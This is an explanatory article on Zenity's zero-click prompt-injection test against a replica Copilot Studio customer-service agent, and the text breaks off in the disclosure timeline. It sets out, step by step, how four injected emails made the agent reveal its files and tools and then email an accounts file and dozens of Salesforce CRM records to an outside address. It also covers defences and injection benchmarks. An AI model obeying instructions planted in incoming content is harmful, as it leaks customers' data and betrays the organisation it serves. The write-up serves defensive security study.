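# Copilot Studio customer-service agents that emailed CRM records to attackers

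## What is a Copilot Studio customer-service agent, and how can a stranger's email start it?

In early 2025, researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, got a customer-service agent to email complete customer records to an address outside the organisation. They did this just by sending emails to the inbox the agent monitored, and nobody on the receiving side opened, clicked or approved anything. Mitchell (2025) reported in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that the agent was the researchers' own copy of one the consultancy McKinsey had built in Microsoft Copilot Studio, and that the records were in a Salesforce test account.

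Copilot Studio is Microsoft's platform for building AI agents with little or no code. An agent is a language model with instructions, data sources and tools, which chooses its own steps to finish a task. The person in an organisation who builds and configures an agent is called its maker, and much of the work is writing plain English and picking options from lists. Microsoft used to call the platform Power Virtual Agents. According to BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, an account by security researchers who reverse-engineered the product, agents in that older version followed structured conversation flows called topics. A customer's words could move the conversation to another branch but could not add a branch. With a newer feature, generative orchestration, a language model plans the steps, and an email can start an agent only if this feature is switched on.

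### The parts of an agent

The maker's instructions are text that sets out the agent's job, the order of the steps and anything it should avoid. Microsoft's Charles Lamanna told reporters that they could include an order never to email a particular address, according to ITPro's *Microsoft expands autonomy of Copilot agents ahead of public preview*. Such an order is part of the text given to the model, and the email system does not enforce it.

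A knowledge source is a file, site or table that the agent may search. Microsoft describes knowledge sources as read-only, meaning the agent can search them but cannot change them. A tool is an operation that the agent may call in another system, such as fetching records from Salesforce or sending an email. Each tool has a name, a description and a set of inputs.

A language model that Microsoft calls the orchestrator does the planning. It turns an incoming message into an ordered list of steps, each with a tool or search to run and the data to pass to it, and the surrounding software carries out the steps. The orchestrator picks a tool largely by how well the tool's name and description match the request, and it can pick only from tools the maker has defined. It also fills in the tool's inputs, unless the maker has fixed a value in advance, which Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* suggests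 for inputs that never vary. If the maker leaves the recipient field of an email tool open, the orchestrator decides where to send the message based on the text it is given.

The remaining part is the event trigger, a setting that starts the agent when something happens, without anyone typing to it. The event can be a new file in a shared folder, a finished task, a set time of day or an arriving email. A connector, Microsoft's term for a link to another service, then sends the agent the details in a message called a "payload". The payload can also include instructions from the agent's maker. In one database trigger, for instance, the default payload is a short instruction to use the content of the changed row.

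Email triggers follow the same pattern. In Microsoft's *Mission 04*, a training exercise about a recruitment agent, the maker adds a trigger named "When a new email arrives". The trigger runs a small automated flow whose last step sends a prompt to the agent. The model can therefore receive the maker's instructions and an outsider's words in a single message.

The agent doesn't run by itself until its maker publishes it. Before that, the maker starts each test by hand and chooses a past event to feed in. Once published, the agent reacts every time the event happens, according to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*.

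### McKinsey's agent

Microsoft (2024) announced its autonomous agents on 21 October 2024, with McKinsey among the early users, and released a video of the McKinsey agent later that month. Zenity's own write-up, *AgentFlayer*, describes the agent in the video. The agent monitors an inbox where clients send requests. When a request arrives, it looks up the client's past engagements, chooses a suitable consultant, and emails them the request and the background they will need.

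ITPro's coverage of the London launch listed what the agent pulled from each email: the client's name and company, the nature of the proposal and its timeframe. The agent then compared these with the client's sector and with similar past work. Computing's *Microsoft showcases virtual employees as it opens AI tour*, also about the launch, added that the agent checked whether the sender had been in touch before and replied to messages. If the agent did reply to clients, it needed an email tool that could reach addresses outside the firm, and restricting it to internal mail would have prevented those replies.

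Zenity describes the whole setup as needing no human engagement, but ITPro reports that the agent passed a request to a person if it had trouble with a step. Otherwise, nobody had to look at a request between its arrival and the email to the consultant.

McKinsey was still running the agent as a pilot. Microsoft reported that the pilot showed lead time could fall by 90% and administrative work by 30%. It described the agent's job as client onboarding, while Zenity calls it customer service. Either way, the agent reads requests from outside the firm and routes them to the right person inside.

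### One request, from inbox to representative

An ordinary request is easiest to follow through Zenity's simplified copy, because Zenity published its parts. Suppose the operations manager of a freight company, Harrow Lines, emails the customer-service address to say that her March invoice is wrong and she needs a corrected one by Friday.

1. The email arrives and the event trigger fires. The trigger passes the contents of the email to the agent as a message. The agent has not called any tool yet.
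2. The model reads that message together with the maker's instructions. It picks out the company, the problem and the deadline, and plans the next steps.
3. The agent searches its knowledge source with a search tool that Copilot Studio supplies. The source is a list of accounts with the representative responsible for each, and the agent reads the entry for Harrow Lines.
4. The agent calls the Salesforce tool for getting records. Salesforce is the firm's customer relationship management system (CRM), the database of its customers and its dealings with them. The model supplies the account to look for, and the tool returns what the CRM holds on Harrow Lines, including earlier requests.
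5. The agent calls the tool for sending email. The model fills in the representative's address from step 3, writes a subject line, and composes a message from the manager's complaint and the CRM records.

The representative now has an email with everything needed to fix the invoice, and the maker can inspect the steps afterwards in an activity log. The lookup in step 4 was limited to Harrow Lines because the model supplied that name, and the email in step 5 went to the representative because the model supplied that address. A maker can build narrower tools or set the values in advance, but in the plain version the model chooses both the name and the address.

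Microsoft advises makers against leaving every decision to the orchestrator. It recommends fixed, rule-based steps for irreversible actions such as payments, suggests human approval for medium-risk work, and lets the model plan freely for low-risk requests such as information lookups. The routing agent looks up information and then emails out what it found, so the maker has to judge which risk level applies to the combination.

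### What has changed since early 2025

Zenity reported its findings to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Generative orchestration was still a preview feature, and Microsoft's *Orchestrate agent behavior with generative AI (preview)* carried the usual warning that preview features are not meant for production use. Microsoft moved generative orchestration and autonomous agents to general release in March, according to its *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2025). On 24 April, Microsoft issued a fix for the problem Zenity had reported.

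The models that run these agents have also changed. Microsoft retired GPT-4o for most customers in late October 2025 and made GPT-4.1 the default, according to its *What's new in Copilot Studio*. By March 2026, people building agents could also choose GPT-5 or several of Anthropic's Claude models for use in production.

A larger change came that summer, when *Meet the new Copilot Studio* (Appleby, 2026) announced a rebuilt version of the platform on 9 June. Microsoft took it out of preview in August. *Copilot Studio's New Harness* (powerplatstack) explained that triggers no longer belong to the agent in this version. The maker builds a workflow, a sequence of steps that starts with the trigger, and adds the agent as one step. Microsoft says control returns to the workflow when the agent finishes. A maker could therefore let the model sort a request and have an ordinary step send the email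 to a fixed recipient.

Outside text can still get into an agent's instructions. In the first exercise of Microsoft's *Workflows*, a training lab, the maker inserts the title of each new to-do item directly into the agent's written instructions so that the agent acts on the right item. This carries little risk because the to-do list is the maker's own, but a maker who did the same with the body of an incoming email would put a stranger's words among the agent's instructions. The workflow in the lab's second exercise starts from email and sorts messages into quote requests, supplier delays, customer inquiries and everything else.

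Makers cannot transfer an agent from the old design to the new one, but Microsoft's *Classic vs. new agent experience* says that existing agents continue to work as before. An agent built on the 2024 pattern, with its own email trigger, may well still be running today.

### Why the inbox takes mail from anyone

A customer-service address has to accept email from people the firm has never heard from. Zenity notes that the inbox is open to everyone because customers send their requests there. The need is clearer in the McKinsey case, where Computing described the agent as handling new client inquiries, because a firm cannot put a new client on a list of approved senders before the client has written. Existing customers are also hard to list because they change jobs, write from private accounts and hand matters over to colleagues.

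Microsoft recommends that makers narrow their triggers, and both of its training exercises with email do this with a subject-line filter. The recruitment agent starts only on messages with "Application" in the subject, and the order workflow only on those with "Order Management". Such a filter cuts down on irrelevant mail but does little against an attacker, because a firm has to tell its customers which phrase to use, and anyone else can type it too.

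### Indirect prompt injection

An open inbox is risky mainly because language models do not reliably treat emails purely as information. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that a model reads while working, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator.

Suppose the manager adds a line at the bottom of the Harrow Lines email telling any AI system that handles the message to put the word "pineapple" in the subject of whatever it sends next. If the injection works, the representative gets an email headed "Pineapple: invoice correction", even though nobody at the firm asked for that word and the maker's instructions don't mention it. A line in a customer's email has changed the subject line, a value that the agent passed to one of its tools.

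Malicious instructions can also arrive in web pages, uploaded files and the data that tools return, according to BeyondTrust. In its example, hidden text in an email leads a summarising agent to find a password in the user's inbox and put it in the web address of an image. The password leaks when the user views the summary. BeyondTrust compares this to EchoLeak, a real vulnerability in the related product Microsoft 365 Copilot.

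Someone who types a hostile request into a chat window is the agent's user. They need access to the chat, which a firm can limit to people who have signed in, and the answer normally comes back to them. The sender of an email needs only the inbox's address, not an account with the firm. When an email starts the agent, no employee is following the exchange, the tools run on the maker's sign-in, and the output goes wherever the agent's email tool sends it.

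The word "indirect" fits these agents a little loosely. In the textbook case, a user makes a request and a separate document contains an instruction to do something else. An agent started by email has no user, so the payload arrives where a user's request would otherwise go. Legitimate emails are also supposed to influence what the agent does, as when the manager's complaint sent it to the Harrow Lines account. The model has to act on some of what a stranger writes and disregard the rest.

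## How did the researchers get the agent to email them customer records?

Zenity's published attack took four emails. The first got the agent to name the files it could search, and the second got it to list its tools. The agent answered the third with a whole file and the fourth with dozens of customer records from Salesforce. Each email carried an indirect prompt injection, and the agent sent every answer to an address the researchers had chosen.

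Zenity described the test in two articles. The first, published in June 2025, covers the agent's design and the first two emails. The second, *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), followed in July and covers the two emails that extracted data. Its author, Tamir Ishay Sharbat, is a threat researcher at Zenity. Zenity had already reported the problem to Microsoft in February.

### The replica

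Zenity's copy, which it called the "Customer Service Autonomous Agent", had the parts described in the Harrow Lines example. Its trigger accepted email from any sender, and its email tool could send messages to addresses outside the organisation. Its only knowledge source was "Customer Support Account Owners.csv", the list of accounts and representatives, which had about 10 rows.

Before attacking the agent, the researchers checked that it worked as intended. Zenity advises builders to list the exact email addresses that can trigger an agent, but a firm can rarely do this for a customer-service inbox.

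According to Zenity, McKinsey's agent fetched customer information from various databases. Zenity chose to replace these with a single connection to Salesforce in its replica. *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), an SC Media report on a conference talk about the test, states that McKinsey's agent too had access to Salesforce records. Zenity's articles don't name the databases, so that detail is uncertain.

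### The first email: names of the knowledge sources

The attacker in this scenario knew only the inbox's address at the start. The first email told the agent to set aside its normal job and email the names of its knowledge sources to an outside address. Zenity used an address at mail.ru, a Russian webmail service, which plainly did not belong to the firm.

The agent called its email tool, and the researchers received the name of the accounts file. The agent probably did not have to open the file to answer, because the file's name was very likely in the text given to the orchestrator before their email arrived.

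Any reply would have been useful to an attacker, because it shows that an agent reads the inbox, that an email is enough to start it, and that its email tool can send to addresses outside the company. If the tool had only been able to email colleagues, the attacker would have received nothing and would have needed another way to get data out.

The file name alone was useful. It is specific to this agent, an outsider would have had trouble guessing it, and it gives a fair idea of the file's contents.

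### The second email: a list of tools

The researchers then changed the working message slightly to ask for the agent's tools instead of its knowledge sources, and sent it to the same inbox. The agent replied with a full list of its tools.

Zenity had added two of the tools on the list: Send-an-email-V2, which sends email, and Get-records, which fetches records from Salesforce. Both names look like the connectors' standard ones, so an attacker who knew Copilot Studio might have guessed them, but the list confirmed that this agent had both tools. Together, they let the agent read customer records and email them out.

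The list also included UniversalSearchTool, which Zenity had not added. It is the platform's built-in tool for searching knowledge sources and is normally hidden. Zenity found this more unsettling than the rest of the list because the agent had revealed part of Microsoft's platform as well as the maker's own settings. Knowing the tool's name is not enough to get data, since an attacker still has to make the agent run a search and send the results.

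SC Media adds that the agent disclosed what its tools did as well as their names. That would help an attacker who did not know the platform, because a description shows what a tool can fetch and what input it needs.

### The third email: the whole accounts file

In the third email, the researchers used the file name from the first reply. They told the agent to write to the outside address again and include information from that file in the body of the message. A few seconds later they had the file's entire contents.

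An ordinary request, such as the Harrow Lines complaint, needs only one row from this file. The third email removed that limit, and the agent sent the rows for every account. A list of who looks after which customer is itself sensitive because it would help a fraudster pose as a customer's usual contact.

The file had only about 10 rows. Zenity says the same technique would work on any knowledge source and the agent can leak about 100 rows at once. Zenity does not explain where the 100-row figure comes from, and a 10-row file is too small to test it, so it is best read as the researchers' estimate.

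The third email provided evidence that the agent would send out stored data in bulk. Until then, the agent had disclosed only facts about its own setup. Nothing in Zenity's account suggests that the fourth email used the contents of the file.

### The fourth email: records from Salesforce

In their last email, the researchers used the tool list from the second reply to give the agent specific instructions for fetching customer records with the Salesforce tool. They also told it to send the results to their address. The agent replied with full CRM records. Zenity puts the number at "dozens, as many as could fit into one email".

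The agent used the same two tools in the same order as it would for the Harrow Lines complaint, but the model requested customer records in general and sent them to the address in the message. The attacker had supplied both values that the maker had left to the model.

Salesforce returned the records in response to a request over a connection that the maker had set up and authorised, so the attack did not depend on any flaw in Salesforce. The researchers never had a Salesforce password or an account with the firm. Zenity calls the attack zero-click because it needed no action by anyone on the receiving side.

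### Dozens of records or the entire CRM?

Zenity claimed more in its publicity than its article supports. In a press release for the conference talk, Zenity (2025) said that a customer support agent "showcased by Microsoft on stage" had leaked "entire CRM databases". Microsoft had showcased McKinsey's agent, but the one that leaked was Zenity's copy. The article's heading for this stage also refers to exfiltrating the company's entire CRM, and *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter by one of the speakers, says that the attacker takes everything the agent can reach, including the entire CRM.

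The article reports one email containing dozens of records. If the Salesforce test account held no more than that, "entire" would be accurate for the test. Zenity doesn't give the total, but its remark that the email held as many records as would fit suggests there were more.

Extracting every record from a larger CRM would take many emails. If a firm had 10,000 customer records and each reply carried 50, an attacker would need 200 successful emails to get them all. At one email a minute, that would take three hours and 20 minutes.

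The sum is right only if every email works. If only half did, the attacker would have to send about 400, and if one in ten did, about 2,000. The attacker would also have to request a different 50 records in each email, for example by working through the alphabet. That seems feasible with a tool that takes search terms, but Zenity's article shows only a single batch.

The size of a batch probably depends more on the model than on the email system. Mail systems accept messages much longer than a few dozen text records, but a language model can read and write only a limited amount of text in one run. This would also explain why Zenity's estimate is higher for the accounts file (about 100 rows) than for Salesforce ("dozens" of records), because a row in that file holds little more than an account and a representative, while a full CRM record has many more fields. A newer model that can write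 more at once might therefore leak more per email.

Sending 200 emails would be more conspicuous than sending one, because each email adds a run to the agent's activity log. A single theft could easily go unnoticed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a commentary by a Microsoft 365 specialist, compares finding one such export in the logs to looking for a needle in a haystack. An attacker also may not want the whole database. Fifty records chosen for their value, such as those of the largest accounts, could seriously harm a firm and would fit in one reply.

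### What Zenity did not report

Zenity does not say how often the emails worked or how many versions the researchers tried before they found wording that worked. A language model can respond differently to the same message, so one successful run, even a filmed one, shows that an attack is possible but not how reliable it is. Zenity calls the first stage "very easy", which suggests few failures.

The articles do not name the model behind the agent either. GPT-4o is a reasonable guess, because Microsoft was still using it in Copilot Studio until October 2025. Models differ in how readily they follow instructions planted in an email, so a result for one model does not directly apply to its successors.

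It is also unclear whether the attacker needed the first two emails. Zenity does not mention trying to skip them and just ask the agent to send whatever customer records it can find. The orchestrator already has the names of its tools and might pick the right one without help. If that works, an attacker needs one email instead of the four Zenity used, and a firm that watches for questions about an agent's setup would get no warning.

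Zenity says the first email made the agent reply to the attacker instead of doing its usual work. It does not say whether the agent also messaged a representative, as it normally would, in any of the four runs. Such a message, with an odd request attached, might have been the only sign of the attack that anyone at the firm would see.

According to Zenity's timeline, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March 2025 and issued a fix in April. Office 365 IT Pros is instinctively suspicious of reports from security researchers because so many are overhyped, but it takes this one seriously because Microsoft's security team did. Microsoft's confirmation supports the claim that an email could take over an agent of this kind, but it doesn't show how many records an attacker could get or how often the attack would succeed.

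### The Black Hat presentation

Sharbat presented the attack with Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. It was one of a group of attacks Zenity called AgentFlayer. The others targeted ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the coding tool Cursor and Salesforce's assistant, Einstein.

SC Media's reporter, who wrote the fullest account of the talk, described the instructions as embedded in the bodies of customer-service queries, so an attack email could look at least partly like the inbox's normal traffic. The reporter also noted that the answers came back quickly. There are no figures for reliability, perhaps because the talk left little time for them. Bargury wrote in a comment on the article that the pair had squeezed 90 minutes of material into 40.

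Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025), the abstract for the talk, mentions getting in and out with a single prompt, which is a loose description of the whole group of attacks. The published sequence for Copilot Studio had four prompts, although the last carried out the theft from Salesforce by itself.

The arrival of the email started the Copilot Studio agent, so nobody had to prompt it. *Pwn the Enterprise* also lists the Einstein and Cursor attacks as zero-click, but both required someone to use the assistant. In the Einstein attack, the attacker submitted a malicious support case through a public web form, which took effect only when a sales representative asked Einstein about cases. Einstein then changed the email addresses in the firm's contact records, which diverted messages meant for customers to the attacker. In the Cursor attack, a developer had to direct Cursor to a planted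 support ticket.

### The case in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, added Zenity's test to *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in November 2025. The test is listed as case AML.CS0037, "Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio".

MITRE classifies the case as an "exercise", its label for researchers' demonstrations. It uses "incident" for activity by real adversaries, such as releasing a software package that secretly copied its users' outgoing emails to an attacker.

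The entry divides the attack into 14 steps and assigns each one to a tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at that point. The steps fall into four groups.

| Steps | What the attacker does | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Looks for a support address that an agent may manage, then writes a prompt asking for a reply to a chosen address | Reconnaissance, resource development |
| 3–6 | Sends the prompt, receives a reply, and infers that email starts the agent and that the agent has an email tool | Initial access, execution, discovery |
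| 7–10 | Sends altered prompts and learns of the accounts file and the Salesforce tool | Execution, discovery |
| 11–14 | Writes a prompt that makes the agent collect the file and the CRM records and email them out | Collection, exfiltration |

MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes the final step in general terms. The attacker gets sensitive information into the inputs of a tool that can write or send data, and the information leaves through an action that looks legitimate. In Zenity's test, the agent used its email tool, with the customer records in the message body and the researchers' address in the recipient field.

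The entry differs from Zenity's account in several places. It begins with the researchers looking through an organisation's website for support addresses, sending emails and checking the automatic replies for signs of an AI agent. Zenity's articles start with an attacker who already has the address. The researchers had built the target themselves, so they did not need to search for it. The search is better understood as a real attacker's first step.

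MITRE also describes a single prompt that collects both the file and the Salesforce records, whereas Zenity used a separate email for each. MITRE says the agent retrieved all the records in the CRM, while Zenity reported dozens. Both could be true if the tool fetched every record but the agent could fit only some of them into the email. Zenity doesn't describe that, however, and MITRE's entry cites no source beyond Zenity's two articles, so the figure of dozens is the one to rely on.

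ATLAS therefore doesn't independently confirm the test. Zenity also helped write the vocabulary. In the announcement of their joint work, Zenity says that it and MITRE added 14 techniques and sub-techniques about AI agents to the catalogue, drawing on a framework that grew out of Zenity's research. These include the techniques for discovering an agent's triggers, knowledge sources and tools, and for exfiltrating data through a tool. The entry is still useful because it gives defenders standard names for each step, which they can use to compare this attack with others.

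ATLAS also includes a similar case from June 2025, in which researchers at the security company Cato Networks planted a prompt in a support ticket on a public service portal. When a support engineer used an AI model to handle the ticket, the model gathered details from other customers' tickets and posted them in a reply that the researchers could read. In both cases, a stranger submitted a request and got back other people's data, but in the Cato Networks case an employee had to start the model.

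### Would the attack reach records in Dynamics 365?

Zenity's demonstration used Salesforce, but many firms that build agents in Copilot Studio keep their customer records in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's own CRM. Dynamics stores its records in Dataverse, a Microsoft database service that agents can also use directly. Nobody appears to have published the same test against Dynamics or Dataverse. The closest test is by the security company Tenable, whose *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports that a simple injection got a Copilot Studio agent to disclose credit card details. The test used dummy customer data in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

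It is still reasonable to infer that the same design would expose Dynamics records. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, notes that these agents take in untrusted email and have access to Dataverse and Outlook. A maker could replace Zenity's Salesforce tool with one that reads Dataverse tables without changing the trigger, the instructions or the email tool. The new tool would have a different name, but the second email in Zenity's sequence asks the agent for the tool's name, and the fourth would then use it.

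How much an attacker could get would depend on the connection. If the agent reads Dataverse with the maker's sign-in, it can reach any record the maker can, which may cover every customer or only one team's customers. A tool that returns one account at a time would also slow the attacker down, in both Dynamics and Salesforce.

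## Why did the agent obey, and why did nothing stop the email?

The agent carried out Zenity's attack with the same operations it uses for genuine requests. The attack worked because no part of the system checked whose instructions the agent was following. This problem starts with how a language model processes text.

### Instructions and emails in one stream of text

The software around a model joins the maker's instructions, the tool descriptions and the incoming email into one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it until its plan or message is complete. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes these inputs as "glued together" and says that models can't reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from.

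Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly built site runs them. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the comparison dangerous because a language model offers no such separation. He thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

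Developers do put markers around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give these sources different levels of authority. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text, and a model can give more weight to other cues. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured this with probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which source it attributes a piece of text to. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text inside different markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When they labelled text written in a user's style as tool output, the probes still mostly classified it as user text.

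This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most. That is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran a more direct test with a related attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. When they reworded the attack text to remove its style but keep its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

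An agent triggered by an incoming email may be easier to attack. In the researchers' agent tests, the planted text arrived in a web page and had to look like something more authoritative. An email that triggers a Copilot Studio agent probably doesn't have to, because it already arrives in place of a user's request.

Microsoft says agents act only on their author's design and instructions, but Zenity's test contradicts this. Microsoft also says an agent follows instructions in the payload as well as those in its general settings, and it encourages makers to put instructions in both places. It warns that conflicts between the two can cause errors or unexpected behaviour. An email with injected instructions creates such a conflict, and the warning suggests that no firm rule gives the maker's text priority.

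### Whose credentials the tools use

The model's mistake would have mattered much less if Salesforce had refused the request. Salesforce decides what to release based on the credentials sent with a request, and here those belonged to the agent's maker. When an incoming email triggers an agent, no other user is present to sign in. According to Microsoft, event triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and an agent can run by itself only if every tool that needs a sign-in uses them too.

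Administrators can forbid maker credentials, but Microsoft warns that event-triggered agents then fail because each tool call needs a live user. The maker of an email-triggered agent built this way therefore had no safer sign-in option. Makers of chat agents do have one, although BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often selects maker credentials by default for them too.

Before a maker publishes an agent with a trigger, Microsoft warns that the agent's users might reach data they shouldn't. That wording describes colleagues who open a shared agent. A maker who hasn't shared the agent could reasonably conclude that the warning doesn't apply, even though anyone who emails the inbox can trigger the agent, which runs with the maker's access.

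The Salesforce request carries a valid sign-in and is for records that the maker is entitled to see. It does not include the email that led to it, so the only difference visible to Salesforce between the lookup for Harrow Lines and the one for the researchers is that the second is for more records.

Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The usual remedy is for the deputy to check what the person asking is allowed to do. David C argues that this check isn't dependable when the deputy is a language model, which is "inherently confusable", and favours limiting what the model can do.

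David C recommends that a model's privileges drop to the level of whoever sent the text it is processing, a rule of thumb that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent following this rule could open at most Harrow Lines' records when processing an email from the Harrow Lines manager, and no records when processing one from an unknown sender. Zenity's agent had the same credentials no matter who sent the email.

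A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio has since announced a public preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on the credentials of an end user, meaning someone with whom the maker has shared the agent. A stranger's email could therefore still trigger an agent that runs with an employee's access, although that access might be narrower than the maker's. Existing triggers will continue to work unchanged.

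Microsoft also gives new agents their own identities in Entra, its directory of accounts, where administrators can see which connectors each agent has. Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that these identities don't change how an agent signs in. Outside Microsoft Teams, the agent's connectors still use the older connection credentials.

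### One message sets both the query and the recipient

The maker's credentials limit what the agent can fetch. Within that limit, the model chose which records to request and where to send them. A maker can give the model these choices by leaving the default settings in place. In Microsoft's training page *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, each tool input starts on "Dynamically fill with AI", and the maker has to change the setting to enter a fixed value. A Microsoft lab exercise shows the same default for the mandatory inputs of a connector tool, the type Zenity used for both Salesforce and email.

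The maker wants the recipient's address to come from the accounts file, but the software doesn't enforce that. The recipient field accepts any valid address, and the model can copy one from anywhere in its context, including the body of the email. A single injected instruction can therefore specify both which records to send and where to send them.

A tool can also require confirmation before it runs. Microsoft recommends this for sensitive work, but the setting is off by default. It wouldn't suit this agent anyway, because the request for confirmation appears in a chat and nobody is there to answer it. The agent would hold up every genuine request along with the attacker's.

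### An ordinary email from an approved account

Little about the outgoing email looked wrong. It came from a mailbox that the agent's maker had connected, through a connector that the organisation allowed. The sender's address was real, and the message needed no malicious attachment. The recipient was outside the firm, but a customer-service account may routinely email outsiders, and many customers use webmail.

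Copilot Studio checks an agent's permissions when it calls a connector. Microsoft says the check establishes whether the organisation's policies let the agent use that connector. These include data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which are meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the organisation. Zenity's agent was allowed to use Salesforce and email, so a check of that kind would not stop the theft. Microsoft adds that someone who steals an agent's identity can't use it to reach Outlook directly, because the platform handles every call. The researchers didn't need to steal an identity, because the agent made the calls for them.

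A firm can also scan the contents of outgoing mail. Scans can recognise card numbers by their format, but names, contact details and notes about past dealings are harder to tell apart from normal correspondence. This agent's job was to put such details in emails. Zenity doesn't say whether its test environment scanned outgoing mail. DLP rules failed to stop the data in ShareLeak, a later test on another Copilot Studio agent.

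### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Zenity's agent had all three, since it had access to private data in Salesforce and the accounts file, took untrusted content from its inbox, and could send email.

If the agent had no private data and only passed each request to a shared mailbox, an attacker could get a list of its tools but would have no customer records to steal. The attacker could still use the email tool for fraud. An injected message could make the agent email a customer, perhaps asking for payment to a new bank account, and checks for forged senders would not flag it because it would come from the firm's real address.

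Untrusted content is harder to remove. If the trigger accepted mail only from employees, a stranger could no longer start the agent, but an employee who forwarded a customer's email would also forward any instructions hidden in it. The attack would then need a person's help, so it would no longer be zero-click. If the trigger accepted mail only from known customers, an attacker could break into one customer's mailbox and write from there. Even if staff retyped every request, the CRM would still contain text that customers wrote, such as earlier complaints. An instruction stored there could reach the model during a routine lookup, much as a planted support case did in Zenity's attack on Salesforce's Einstein.

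The outward channel is the easiest of the three to cut in this case because the replica only had to email the firm's own representatives, unlike an agent that also replies to clients. If the agent could send only internal mail, the researchers would have received nothing in reply. An injected email could still make it collect every record it could reach and send them to the wrong colleague, or send staff false instructions from a familiar account.

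Internal email can also leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) described a flaw in another Microsoft agent, which could email a user's own inbox without approval and include images stored on outside websites. When the user opened such an email, the mail program requested the image from the attacker's site, and the request could carry a link for downloading the user's files. The same attack on the customer-service agent would require that its email tool permit such images and that a representative open the message, which representatives do as part of their job.

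Removing any one of the three elements would have stopped the theft as Zenity carried it out. But any text from strangers that still reached the model could still influence it. Willison notes that when researchers report such leaks in finished products, vendors mostly respond by blocking the route the data took out. A company that assembles its own agent from separate tools has to notice for itself that it has combined all three elements.

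### Why firmer written instructions do not close the gap

A maker cannot rely on firmer instructions to avoid these trade-offs. Zenity had given its replica detailed instructions, and the agent followed them until the researchers' emails arrived. A stricter instruction, such as never to write to outside addresses, would enter the same stream of text as the attack. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical survey, describes an injected instruction as competing with the legitimate ones. The agent may usually follow the maker's instruction, but nothing guarantees that it will.

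A line telling the agent which instructions in emails to ignore is also hard to word. If it covered all of them, the agent couldn't act on the Harrow Lines manager's request for a corrected invoice. If it covered only malicious ones, the model would have to decide which those are, and an attacker could keep rephrasing.

Written instructions still have some value. Microsoft's data-protection practices include giving the agent guidance on handling payloads, and David C says that clearly marking outside text can make injection harder. Newer models also resist familiar attacks well, but in a test by Ye and colleagues, that resistance did not carry over to a new form of the same command. They gave agents a web page to summarise, with a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. A standard injection succeeded at most 2% of the time on every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When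 the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the attack succeeded between 56% and 70% of the time on all the models.

Larger tests have had similar results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and British and American government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models tested included some from the GPT-5 and Claude families, which Copilot Studio now offers. Developers have since released stronger models, and Gray Swan has kept repeating the competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

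These rates don't transfer directly to a customer-service inbox. The competition was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, whereas Zenity's researchers used their first two emails to learn about the agent. It was harder in another respect, because most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to hide what had happened. When an email starts the agent, no user reads its answer, so the attacker doesn't need to hide anything there.

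A low success rate also protects an open inbox less than it seems to, because the attacker can write again. If each email had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight emails would give the attacker a better than even chance of at least one success. At 0.5%, it would take 139. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a firm may notice a run of strange messages. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with 22 models in which repetition helped attackers. On a selected set of attacks from the competition, a single try got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the test cases, depending on the model, and ten tries raised that to nearly 100% for most models.

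## What did Microsoft fix in April 2025, and what did that leave open?

In April 2025, Microsoft made a change that stopped Zenity's emails from working, but didn't tell Zenity what it had changed. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly an injection classifier, a model or filter that tries to recognise and block injected instructions. If that is right, the fix made a hostile email less likely to reach the agent but did not limit what the agent could do if one got through.

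### The disclosure

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives and rates reports of vulnerabilities in Microsoft products. Zenity published a timeline of its dealings with MSRC, which all took place in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
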